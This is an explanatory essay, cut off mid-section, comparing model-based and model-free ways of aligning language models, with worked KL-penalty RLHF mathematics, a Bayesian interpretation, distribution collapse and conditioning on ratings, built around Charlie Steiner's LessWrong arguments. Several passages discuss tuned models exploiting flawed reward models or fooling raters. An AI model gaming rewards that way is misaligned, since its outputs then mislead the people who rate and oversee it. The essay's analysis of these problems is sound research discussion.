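# Model-based and model-free approaches to aligning language models, and what each does to interpretability and calibration

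## What do model-based and model-free mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at being an assistant. They then have two broad ways to align it, in the everyday sense of making it do what people want. They can retrain the network with rewards until it produces the wanted outputs, or they can leave it as a predictor and get the behaviour from a procedure around it that decides what to ask, picks among samples or plans with the predictions.

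The terms model-free and model-based come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, and they roughly fit these options. In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued that the model-based option would leave more structure for people to interpret and would keep the predictor's probabilities trustworthy.

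### From predictor to policy

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives a probability for each token in the light of everything before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. For a text of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, that comes to

$$P(abc)=P(a)\times P(b \mid a)\times P(c \mid ab)$$

The training loss at each position in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

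Much of the later argument depends on a property of the log loss. Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, in natural-logarithm units. At 90% the average loss is 0.76, and at 99% it is 1.39. The loss is lowest when the assigned probability equals the true frequency, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

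A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model has this form if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. It lacks a reward, a number that grades what the policy does. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from people's choices. *GPT 2 preference learning* traces the method to work that Christiano and colleagues published with OpenAI in 2017, in which people watched short clips of simple video games and picked the one that looked more correct. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019.

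The usual recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of requests and good responses. In the account of *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025), this step locates the model as something that answers requests, and RLHF then trains it in what a good answer is. The tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human annotators mark the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those marks. It gives each answer a score *r*, commonly on the assumption that

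$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so that a larger gap in score means a surer preference. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. The RLHF Book counts RLHF as one component of what developers now call post-training, a longer series of steps that also includes the supervised kind.

### Searching and playing by reflex

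In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts what will happen next given the current situation and the action taken. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Model-Based Methods*, divides it into $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in situation $s'$ after doing $a$ in $s$, and $R(s,a,s')$, the reward for that step, both learned from experience. A model-based agent uses such predictions to compare actions, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions lead to reward, without an explicit predictor of their consequences.

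The definition of "model-based" is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts a method as model-based if it uses the predictor either for planning or for improving a policy during training. In the second case, the finished agent may act without looking ahead. By contrast, OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter on kinds of algorithm in the company's teaching guide, describes agents that store no explicit policy and plan each time they act. For questions about what an observer can read, it matters most whether the system uses predictions of outcomes when it chooses an action.

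Chess shows the difference well because the same program can play both ways. Leela Chess Zero has a network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move. The program can simply play the most probable move. It can also search, which means trying a move, applying the rules of chess to get the resulting position, evaluating that position with the network, and repeating this along many lines before choosing the move that did best. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered both versions in a tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Leela's move network alone reached an Elo rating of 2292, and with 400 simulated lines per decision Leela reached 2858. Under the standard Elo formula, the version with search would be expected to score about 96 points in 100 games against the version without it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, was rated 1777 without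 search and 2470 with it.

A network can still play chess very well without searching. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate the move evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that does search. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, without any search. However, it had learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, and it did not fully match Stockfish's performance.

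A search tree records which moves the program considered, where it expected them to lead and how it scored the results. A network that plays without searching leaves no such record, so researchers have to extract the equivalent from its internals. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a recent Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained sparse substitutes for its layers, whose components each tend to represent one recognisable thing, and then suppressed components to see which move probabilities changed. In one position White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The analysis traced this to the network giving too much weight to defensive duties around a white pawn. A search would have found the checkmate after looking one move ahead and recorded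 it in the tree. But the tree would not show why the network preferred the pawn capture, because search uses the network's judgements without explaining them.

### What counts as the world?

In chess, it is clear what the model in "model-based" and "model-free" represents. With language models, it could represent several things, and people who use these terms often have different ones in mind.

The world may be the text itself. The situation is then everything written so far, the action is a token, and the next situation is the old text with that token added. These dynamics are fully known, so the model doesn't have to learn them. The next situation becomes uncertain when someone or something else writes part of the text. Zhu considers a transcript in which an agent's actions alternate with the observations that follow them. A language model acts as a policy when it predicts the next action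 in this transcript, and as a world model when it predicts the next observation. One network trained on one objective can do both. Zhu cautions, however, that a base model's plausible continuations do not guarantee correct predictions of what an unfamiliar action would bring about.

The world may be an environment beyond the text, such as a website, where an action is a click and a world model predicts the page that will load. Zhu describes systems that keep this model separate and use it as a simulator for planning, and others that train the same knowledge into the policy.

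The world being modeled may also be the person who rates the output. A reward model predicts which answer a human will prefer, so RLHF includes a learned model of the rater from the start, and calling the whole procedure model-free sounds odd. The important difference is whether the finished system still uses the reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model shapes the policy during training, and the finished policy answers without it. A developer could instead keep the reward model running, draw several answers to each question, and return the one with the highest score. The choice of answer would then depend on an explicit prediction about the rater, although both setups use the same policy and reward model.

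In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built a system that makes the boundary even harder to draw. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, entirely on text records of board games. It can write the position that follows a move, list legal moves with their chances of winning, and name the best one, so it serves as world model, evaluator and policy. In one arrangement, a conventional search program uses the network for all three roles and needs no game engine. In another, the researchers trained the network to write out a search tree as text, ending with its chosen move. This second system looks ahead and compares outcomes as a model-based agent does, but it has no separate predictor, since one set of weights generates the whole search as a single stream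 of tokens.

People disagree about whether ordinary language models are model-based or model-free. In the LessWrong discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant considered them model-free. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that the usual data and training make them model-based even before RLHF. Seth Herd, who worked on reward and decision-making in neuroscience and wrote the main answer, doubted that the label helps much because he thought "model-based" becomes vague once a system is more complex than simple reinforcement learning.

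A schematic example from the same discussion helps explain this. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input, trained with a standard model-free algorithm, learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A network with memory, trained the same way but given the history of its rewards, fails a few times after a swap and then changes levers, even with its weights frozen. The model-free algorithm has produced a model-based network, which has learned something equivalent to a model of a world in which levers sometimes swap.

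The commenter gave that example to criticize *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by a researcher who writes as TurnTrout. A later note to the essay limits its thesis to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, the family usually used for RLHF. The commenter argued that the thesis fails even for these algorithms, since they can produce a planner that seeks reward. That does seem possible, but how often it happens in language models is an empirical question that the lever example can't answer.

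"Model-based" can describe a training algorithm, a computation that a network has learned, or the way a system is put together. A base model may well have learned a model-based computation. Designers have the most direct control over how the system is put together, and Steiner's proposal makes the most sense if it is about that kind of design choice.

### Steiner's argument

"Take 10: Fine-tuning with RLHF is aesthetically unsatisfying" is one of a series of short opinion posts that Steiner set out to write daily as an exercise. The post makes an argument, but it reports no experiment and contains no derivation, and its title suggests that the complaint starts from taste.

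Steiner starts with the base model, which he grants may contain agents, since people with aims wrote much of the text it imitates. But its output at each step is a probability distribution that training has pushed towards calibration, where probabilities match frequencies. He values this because he thinks a predictor that answers conditional questions well (what follows, given that this is so?) is nearly as good as seeing the future, both for forecasting and for generating text. Logarithmic loss does push the model towards calibration, but that does not show that the model becomes calibrated, and the push applies only to text like the training text. The model will also answer conditional questions about things unlike anything in its training documents, but the loss gives no reason to expect those answers to be calibrated.

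The next premise is that RLHF turns this predictor into an optimiser. If "yes" follows the earlier phrase 70% of the time, and raters approve of "yes" in the same proportion, a policy rewarded only for approval does best to say "yes" every time. Its probabilities now steer the text, and it earns no reward for matching them to a frequency. Steiner describes RLHF as cannibalising a world model, in place, to build an agent that pushes text towards favoured outcomes. His example is a tuned model that would reach a high-scoring passage by abruptly producing an invitation to a wedding party. He did not think this dangerous in itself, but it bothered him that the known remedies were stopping training early and patching faults as they appeared.

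He therefore concludes that one should use the model as a model. He suggests that a more model-based approach may expose more interpretable structure, both to human designers and to an AI that reflects on itself, and would preserve calibrated prediction. His next post, Take 11, explains why self-reflection matters. An AI acting in the real world will have to weigh actions that affect its own hardware and software, so it will need to examine itself while in use as well as during training. Presumably a system has something definite to examine if its predictions exist as a separate part, but Steiner does not say this explicitly, and he offers no design. The step from "use it as a model" to "more interpretable structure" is the least supported in the post.

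RLHF with a penalty for straying from the original model's probabilities has been interpreted as Bayesian inference. On that interpretation, the tuned model is still a predictor, but one with oddly over-updated beliefs. Steiner accepts that some such view is available and that no sharp boundary separates prediction from action, but he finds it much more useful to see the tuned model as an agent in a world of text. He also grants that one sometimes does want an agent that just produces the good text, and that RLHF is built from useful parts. He warns optimists that a better way to use a predictor would probably make systems more capable too, and that interest in capability could easily crowd out interest in alignment.

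One reader asked Steiner whether he expected RLHF to destroy a model's ability to represent that anybody might utter a racist slur, as well as its readiness to produce one. RLHF is meant to remove that readiness, but losing the knowledge that people say slurs would damage the model. Steiner replied that he thinks of the model more as representing a universe of pure text and steering through it away from slurs than as representing people who speak. His reply leaves the question open, and only measurement can answer it.

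Someone raised a sharper objection in an exchange about another of his posts that month, asking why reinforcement learning should produce agents in a way that pretraining does not. Pretraining can be seen as behaviour cloning, in which a system learns a policy by imitating demonstrations, in this case text from the internet. Both procedures yield a network that outputs probabilities for the next token. Steiner answered that anything looks like an agent if its goal is to produce whatever it produces, and that such a description explains nothing. He is right, but the objection still means that the argument cannot rest on the word "agent" and needs measurable evidence of the supposed losses.

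### Two separate claims

Steiner's conclusion makes two claims, one about calibration and one about interpretable structure, and either could be true without the other. A base model left unchanged keeps whatever calibration it had, but that doesn't make its internal workings easier to interpret. A chess program can show a search tree that is easy to read even though its estimates of the winning chances are all badly wrong.

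Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives many claims a probability of 70%, and about 70% of them turn out true, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

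Next-token training pushes a language model towards calibration about text. If most writers repeat a popular falsehood, a well-calibrated predictor of their writing will give the falsehood a high probability. Researchers who test calibration usually want to know instead whether the model's confidence in an answer matches how often the answer is correct. A base model could do well on this test because correct answers are common in what people write, but training on log loss does not guarantee it. If a model becomes less calibrated about text after RLHF, it has not necessarily lost the knowledge behind its old probabilities, since the network may still represent odds that its outputs no longer express.

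The claim about structure also needs to be split in two. If a design separates prediction from choice, an observer can read, at the interface between them, which outcomes the system predicted and how it ranked them. This follows from the design, provided the predicted outcomes are in a form people can read and actually determine the choice. Whether the predictor's internals are also easier to understand than those of a network retrained by reward depends on the learned weights, so it can't be determined from the design alone.

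## What does reinforcement learning do to a predictor's probabilities?

Suppose that a base model can answer a message in only three ways. It gives a curt reply with probability 0.5, an adequate one with probability 0.3 and a thorough one with probability 0.2, and a reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2. The numbers are made up, but with only three replies we can calculate exactly what training on reward does to the probabilities. The result depends heavily on the weight of the KL penalty, which discourages the tuned model from moving away from the base model.

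### Reward on its own

Reinforcement learning in its plainest form maximises expected reward, the average score of the texts that the model writes. If the model gives text *x* the probability $\pi(x)$, and the text has reward $r(x)$, this average is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$$

The base model in the example has an expected reward of 0.7. Moving one hundredth of the probability from the curt reply to the thorough one adds 0.02, and moving the same amount from the adequate reply adds 0.01. No term in the formula offsets these gains. The maximum is 2, and the model reaches it only by giving the thorough reply every time. The same holds for any number of texts, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

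Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and trace it to the objective itself. Because a model learns from its own samples, poor exploration can make it settle on the first good text it happens to write, but the optimum would be the same if training tried every possible text equally often. Even with a reward that captured human preferences exactly, the optimum would give no probability to a text that was only slightly worse than the best.

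The outcome of reinforcement learning is less definite when several outputs tie for the highest reward. Developers often train reasoning models on pass-or-fail rewards, where a program checks whether the answer to a problem is right. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one right answer then scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over a thousand right answers. Expected reward doesn't favor either model, so the result depends on how training happens to proceed. Korbak's forum version of the 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* shows samples from a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model wrote "Paris" as often as it could, although one mention was enough.

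Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. A commenter on the forum version argued that a policy should often have no randomness, because the model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. Anyone who wants ten different drafts could reward variety. Another commenter answered that staying close to the data is the principled choice if you want a good prediction of the world. Both seem right about their own case. A chess program loses little by always playing its best move, but people who need the odds get little use from a forecaster who always presents the most likely outcome as certain.

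### What the penalty does to the optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a tuned model $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree on every text and positive otherwise. RLHF commonly subtracts it from the expected reward, with a weight $\beta$ that sets how much reward a given departure from the base model has to earn:

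$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

With β = 1, always giving the thorough reply now scores worse than leaving the base model unchanged. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which reduces its total to 0.39. The unchanged base model has no penalty, so its total stays at 0.7.

To find the best distribution, write each reward as $\beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which changes nothing, and gather everything under one logarithm:

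$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The expression in the denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let *Z* be its sum over all texts, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman gives this proof for any positive β and any reward with an upper limit. In the example, *Z* is 2.79 when β = 1. The optimum for each setting is as follows:

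| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| Adequate | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.00007 | 0 |
| Thorough | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.99993 | 1 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a model at that optimum cannot collapse, because every option keeps a probability above zero. Every probability does stay above zero, but at β = 0.1 the curt reply's probability is five in a billion, so the model has collapsed for all practical purposes.

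The formula is easier to use when it compares two texts, because *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

At the optimum, if *a* and *b* have equal rewards, the penalty keeps their odds as they were in the base model. The formula also shows how well the base model protects against absurd text with a mistakenly high score, such as Steiner's sudden wedding invitation. If the base model gives one text a millionth of another's probability, the less likely text needs a reward 13.8 points higher to become equally likely when β = 1, but only 1.4 points higher when β = 0.1.

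### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The optimum has this form, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so we first subtract 2 from every reward in the example. This doesn't change the optimum, because *Z* absorbs the shift. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.14 for the curt reply, 0.37 for the adequate one and 1 for the thorough one. If a rater accepts each kind of reply with those probabilities, and the base model is unchanged, the rater accepts about 38% of its replies. Of the accepted replies, 53% are thorough, the same share as in the table. The trained optimum is therefore the base model's distribution over replies, conditional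 on the rater accepting the reply.

Korbak and colleagues use an example in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The likelihood is then a real probability, so the optimum at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Reward models fitted to comparisons allow a similar interpretation. Under the usual formula for preferences, a one-point gap in score means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds between the two answers by 2.7, which is equivalent to updating on one such judgement. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.7 to the tenth power, about 22,000. This is equivalent to updating on ten independent judgements, so it overcounts the evidence if there was only one.

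Even a correct update changes what the probabilities are about. Suppose a base model has learned the 70% frequency of "yes" from the earlier example, and raters score "yes" one point above "no". At the optimum for β = 1, the model says "yes" 86% of the time. That may be a sound answer to what text a rater would approve, but it no longer matches how often "yes" follows the phrase. At β = 0.1 the figure is above 99.99%, and it is hard to name any real frequency that it would match. Under the Bayesian reading, the update therefore avoids total collapse but does not preserve the base model's calibration.

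In practice, nobody can calculate the optimum directly for a language model, because *Z* is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference is a standard way around this problem. It takes a family of distributions that a computer can handle, here those the network can produce with different weights, and searches for the one with the lowest divergence from the posterior. The identity for $J_\beta$ shows that training on the penalised reward minimises this same divergence, because $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the weights. Training needs only texts that the current model writes, their rewards, and the probabilities that the two models give them.

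### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that aligning a language model involves two separate problems. Modelling means choosing the distribution one wants, and inference, in the statistician's sense, means producing samples from that distribution or something close to it. A developer can make a mistake in either. For example, the chosen distribution may give flattering answers high probability, or training may fail to get close to a good target.

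Exponentiating a reward gives one kind of target. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear could instead take the base model, set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and scale up all the others by the same factor. The chatbot would otherwise talk as before. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2, for example, would give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

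One can also start with a target distribution and derive a reward that produces it. If the reward for each text is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its base probability, the formula returns exactly the target distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to steer a simple model to a chosen mixture of two bell curves. Penalised reinforcement learning could therefore, in principle, produce calibrated probabilities. Ordinary RLHF isn't designed to do this because its reward measures how good a text is, and nothing ensures that this measure includes the correction calibration would need.

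The developer can do the inference by changing the weights, or by leaving the base model alone and filtering its samples, as the imaginary rater did. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, approximate the same optimum by sampling from models whose weights they can't change. The separation thus makes fine-tuning and sampling two ways of approaching the same target. It also makes model-free and model-based methods harder to distinguish by the outputs they aim to produce. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list both reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and ordinary prompting among the ways to get a conditional prediction from a language model.

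Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success of RLHF. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a thesis, treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, the broader family of methods that fit a model to a target distribution. The argument explains why tuned models stay fluent and varied. But the reward still determines which texts the target favours, so describing RLHF as distribution matching doesn't reduce the damage a faulty reward does.

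### From the optimum to a trained network

The equivalence is exact at the optimum, but a network in training may stop short of it or move toward a different policy, and the objective penalizes some errors only lightly. For example, a policy that never gives the curt reply but keeps the other two in the right proportion scores 0.83 at β = 1. The optimum scores 1.03 and the base model 0.70, so this policy scores better than the base model even though it has lost a reply it should give 18% of the time.

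The reason is that the formula for $J_\beta$ uses reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's own texts and so omits any text the model never writes. Forward KL averages over the target's texts and would give this policy an infinite penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the usual choice of reverse KL to convenience, since it requires samples only from the model in training, while forward KL is intractable. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions between a tuned model and its starting point. As β rose, the reverse divergence shrank drastically but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, as one would expect if the model was avoiding unlikely text while also dropping much that had been likely.

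Reverse KL also has an advantage when a model with an old skill learns a new one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, takes probability from the old skill to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning can shift the new behaviour without changing the old.

Dymetman built a model small enough to calculate everything. It writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the base model writes one of them about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably match the last symbol to the first. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The base model,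 restricted to passing sequences, would have given about 49% to the six with a different middle symbol, which the trained model almost never writes.

The model's short memory doesn't fully explain the collapse, because other settings of the same small model come nearly twice as close to the target distribution. When β is small, even a slight gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, and repeating one safe sequence is the easiest way to pass. Dymetman saw collapse at small β even after he gave the model enough memory to represent the target. He presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large networks, which can easily look back at earlier symbols.

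Sampling can also keep training from reaching the optimum. If the original example had a fourth reply with a prior probability of one in a million and a reward of 4, the optimum at β = 0.1 would give that reply more than 99% of the probability. A training run that learns from a few thousand of its own samples will most likely never sample it, and will settle on the thorough reply. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related limit, which is that the update tends to suppress whatever the base model rarely writes because it multiplies that model's probabilities. Missing the optimum can be a good thing if the unlikely reply gets its high reward from a flaw in the reward model.

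How long training lasts can matter as much as the penalty. A commenter on the forum version noted that with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used in RLHF, a well-tuned run can do without the penalty because PPO already limits how far the model moves at each update. In an idealised version, each step maximises reward minus a penalty of weight 10 for moving away from the *current* model. By the formula for the optimum, each step then multiplies every probability by $e^{r/10}$ and rescales. After ten steps the total factor is $e^{r}$, which is the optimum for β = 1. After a hundred steps it is $e^{10r}$, the optimum for β = 0.1. Stopping early therefore acts like a large β, and training indefinitely leads to collapse. PPO only approximates such steps, so a real run will match this calculation only roughly.

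This may also explain a regularity that Korbak and colleagues listed as an open problem. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal model for a given β has an average reward σ²/β higher than the base model's and a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then σ times the square root of twice the divergence, whatever β is. A training run that passed through these optima from large β to small would therefore show the relationship that Bai and colleagues found.

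### The penalty in recent training recipes

Some published methods for training reasoning models keep the penalty, and others drop it. Dymetman reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with the penalty, and that two other groups argued the same year that the penalty was too conservative for long chains of reasoning and should be dropped. In 2026 Hwang and colleagues still describe the penalty as usual, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also says that most practical methods include one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps a penalty and changes how it assigns credit to individual tokens. In its tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reverse KL did better than forward KL at mathematics, probably because forward KL kept too much randomness for the task.

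The argument for dropping the penalty is that it can reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the penalty's coefficient in GRPO to 0.04 for long training runs on mathematics, which delayed collapse but left accuracy substantially lower. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the conflicting findings. The penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is already capable, but it keeps a weak model close to its poor initial behavior.

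A penalty coefficient of 0.04 is also weak. In the formula with a pass-or-fail reward, it multiplies the odds of a passing answer by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but with a factor that large, the optimal model would almost never fail, even if the base model almost never passed. The effect of a given coefficient also depends on how often the base model passes. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% passing answers requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. For recipes with a coefficient near zero, the length of the run and the details of the algorithm probably matter more to the final probabilities than the presence of a KL term does.

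### Steiner's reply

Steiner knew the Bayesian result but still preferred to call the tuned model an agent rather than an over-updated predictor. He noted that RLHF weights each piece of data far more heavily than a Bayesian update would. He later described the agent's policy as the set of multipliers it applies to the base model's probabilities, with the KL penalty limiting how far it can raise or lower them. In the three-reply example at β = 1, the multipliers are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. In this description, the base model's probabilities act as a world that the agent can change only to a limited extent.

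But those multipliers are also the Bayesian likelihoods, apart from a constant factor, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Hubinger and colleagues, who favour treating language models as predictors, were unsure that this was the best framework for RLHF.

The predictor description is informative when the likelihood corresponds to a real event, such as a rater's approval, and training gets close to the optimum. You can then use it to make definite predictions, for instance that two continuations with equal reward will keep their original odds. With a small β, or with no penalty and a long run, the likelihood no longer corresponds to any event, and the network may drop text that the optimum would keep. Steiner's description fits that case better, because you can predict more about the output from the reward than from the base model's probabilities.

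## How can a predictor be steered by conditioning and sampling?

A developer can steer a base model without training it on a reward, either by choosing the text it continues or by choosing among the texts it writes. The model stays a predictor in both cases, as Steiner wanted. However, choosing among samples takes extra compute at every use, and the amount can become enormous when the wanted text is rare.

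### Conditioning by prompt

A base model gives the probability of each continuation given the text so far, so a prompt works as a condition. To get a summary, you can paste in an article and add "In short:", since a summary usually follows those words. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as sampling from an imagined world in which the prompt appeared in the training text. You could, for example, give the model a description of a researcher starting a project and ask for a report from one year later. To write a likely report, the model would have to predict what the researcher did in between.

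The model may also infer earlier events, and its inferences depend on the information it has. In one of the paper's examples, Evan Hubinger himself moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with more information might infer that there had been an earthquake.

A prompt can only specify what somebody would observe, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. The words "New York Times" above an article are weaker evidence that the newspaper published it than the article's presence on the newspaper's website, because anyone can type the name. Training data that included each document's web address would allow a more precise condition, but people can fake or mislabel addresses too.

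### Conditioning on ratings

If the training texts carry ratings, a user can prompt the model for text with a particular rating. The developer collects ratings of many texts, puts each rating in front of its text, and trains the model to predict the next token as usual. The model learns which texts go with which ratings, so when the user starts the prompt with a high rating, the model continues with the kind of text that tends to follow one.

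In the three-reply example, suppose the base model writes 1,000 replies, of which 500 are curt, 300 adequate and 200 thorough. The imaginary rater accepts about 68 of the curt replies, 110 of the adequate ones and all 200 thorough ones. A model trained to predict the accepted replies minimizes its log loss by giving the three kinds probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. RLHF at β = 1 has the same optimum, but here the model is trained to match frequencies. It also learns what rejected replies look like, because it is trained to predict them when the label is "rejected".

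The method comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a transformer on recorded play, in which each step listed the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. They then entered a high total reward and had the transformer predict the actions that would go with it. In tests that included Atari games, it matched or beat the leading model-free methods for learning from fixed recordings.

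Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used automatic scorers to rate text for toxicity or personal information, and code for conformity to a style guide. They then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trained small models from scratch on the marked text. When the prompt contained the "good" marker, the models produced unwanted text up to ten times less often than models with ordinary pretraining, while keeping their performance on other language tasks. Using the markers from the start also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

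Those scorers were computer programs that checked for fairly simple properties. It is harder to rate whether advice is wise or an argument is honest, and the model can learn only as much about a quality as the ratings show.

### Steiner's case for conditioning

Later in December 2022, Steiner argued that conditioning on ratings was better than RLHF for the language models of the time, partly because it preserves more variety. With a small KL penalty, RLHF removes any variation that lowers the score, while a conditioned model approximates the whole range of text that earned a given rating. This variety helps someone sifting through several continuations for something specific but hard to describe, and it suits products that suggest text as people type.

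He also thought that conditioning would exploit raters less, as long as the user asks for a high score that people still regularly get. This resembles quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best part of a distribution instead of taking the best item. Arithmetic supports him. If a user asks for text in the top tenth of ratings, no text can become more than ten times as likely as before. A trick that fools raters and appears in one text out of 100,000 would then appear in at most one out of 10,000. If the user asks for the top 100,000th instead, the trick could appear in every text the model writes.

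RLHF with a KL penalty has no such cap. At β = 1, scoring a text 20 points too high multiplies its probability relative to other texts by about 485 million. A developer could get some of the same protection by capping the reward. The benefit therefore comes from choosing a moderate target, and conditioning on an ordinary rating makes that easy.

Steiner admitted that his headline claim was hyperbolic. Learning the whole distribution of text for every rating is harder than learning to write one good answer, so he expected worse performance, although decision transformers had been somewhat competitive with other methods. A conditioned model still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. He attributed this to the policies that get the highest scores, whichever method finds them.

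Steiner was also unsure how useful conditioning would be for an AI that acts in the real world, where a variety of typical policies seems less valuable. Another difficulty in that setting is that conditioning on good outcomes can select for luck as well as good decisions. For example, many of the largest gains in a record of people's finances may belong to lottery winners, so a model that predicts the behaviour of people with very large gains may buy lottery tickets. Steiner expected that solving the problems shared by both methods would require models that can take feedback about how they generalise. He thought this would fit RLHF better, because using RLHF means deliberately departing from the process that produced the training text.

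### Rejection sampling and its cost

Another way to reach a target distribution is to leave the base model as it is and discard some of its output. Korbak and colleagues give rejection sampling as the simplest example. The base model writes a text, and a program accepts it with probability

$$e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$$

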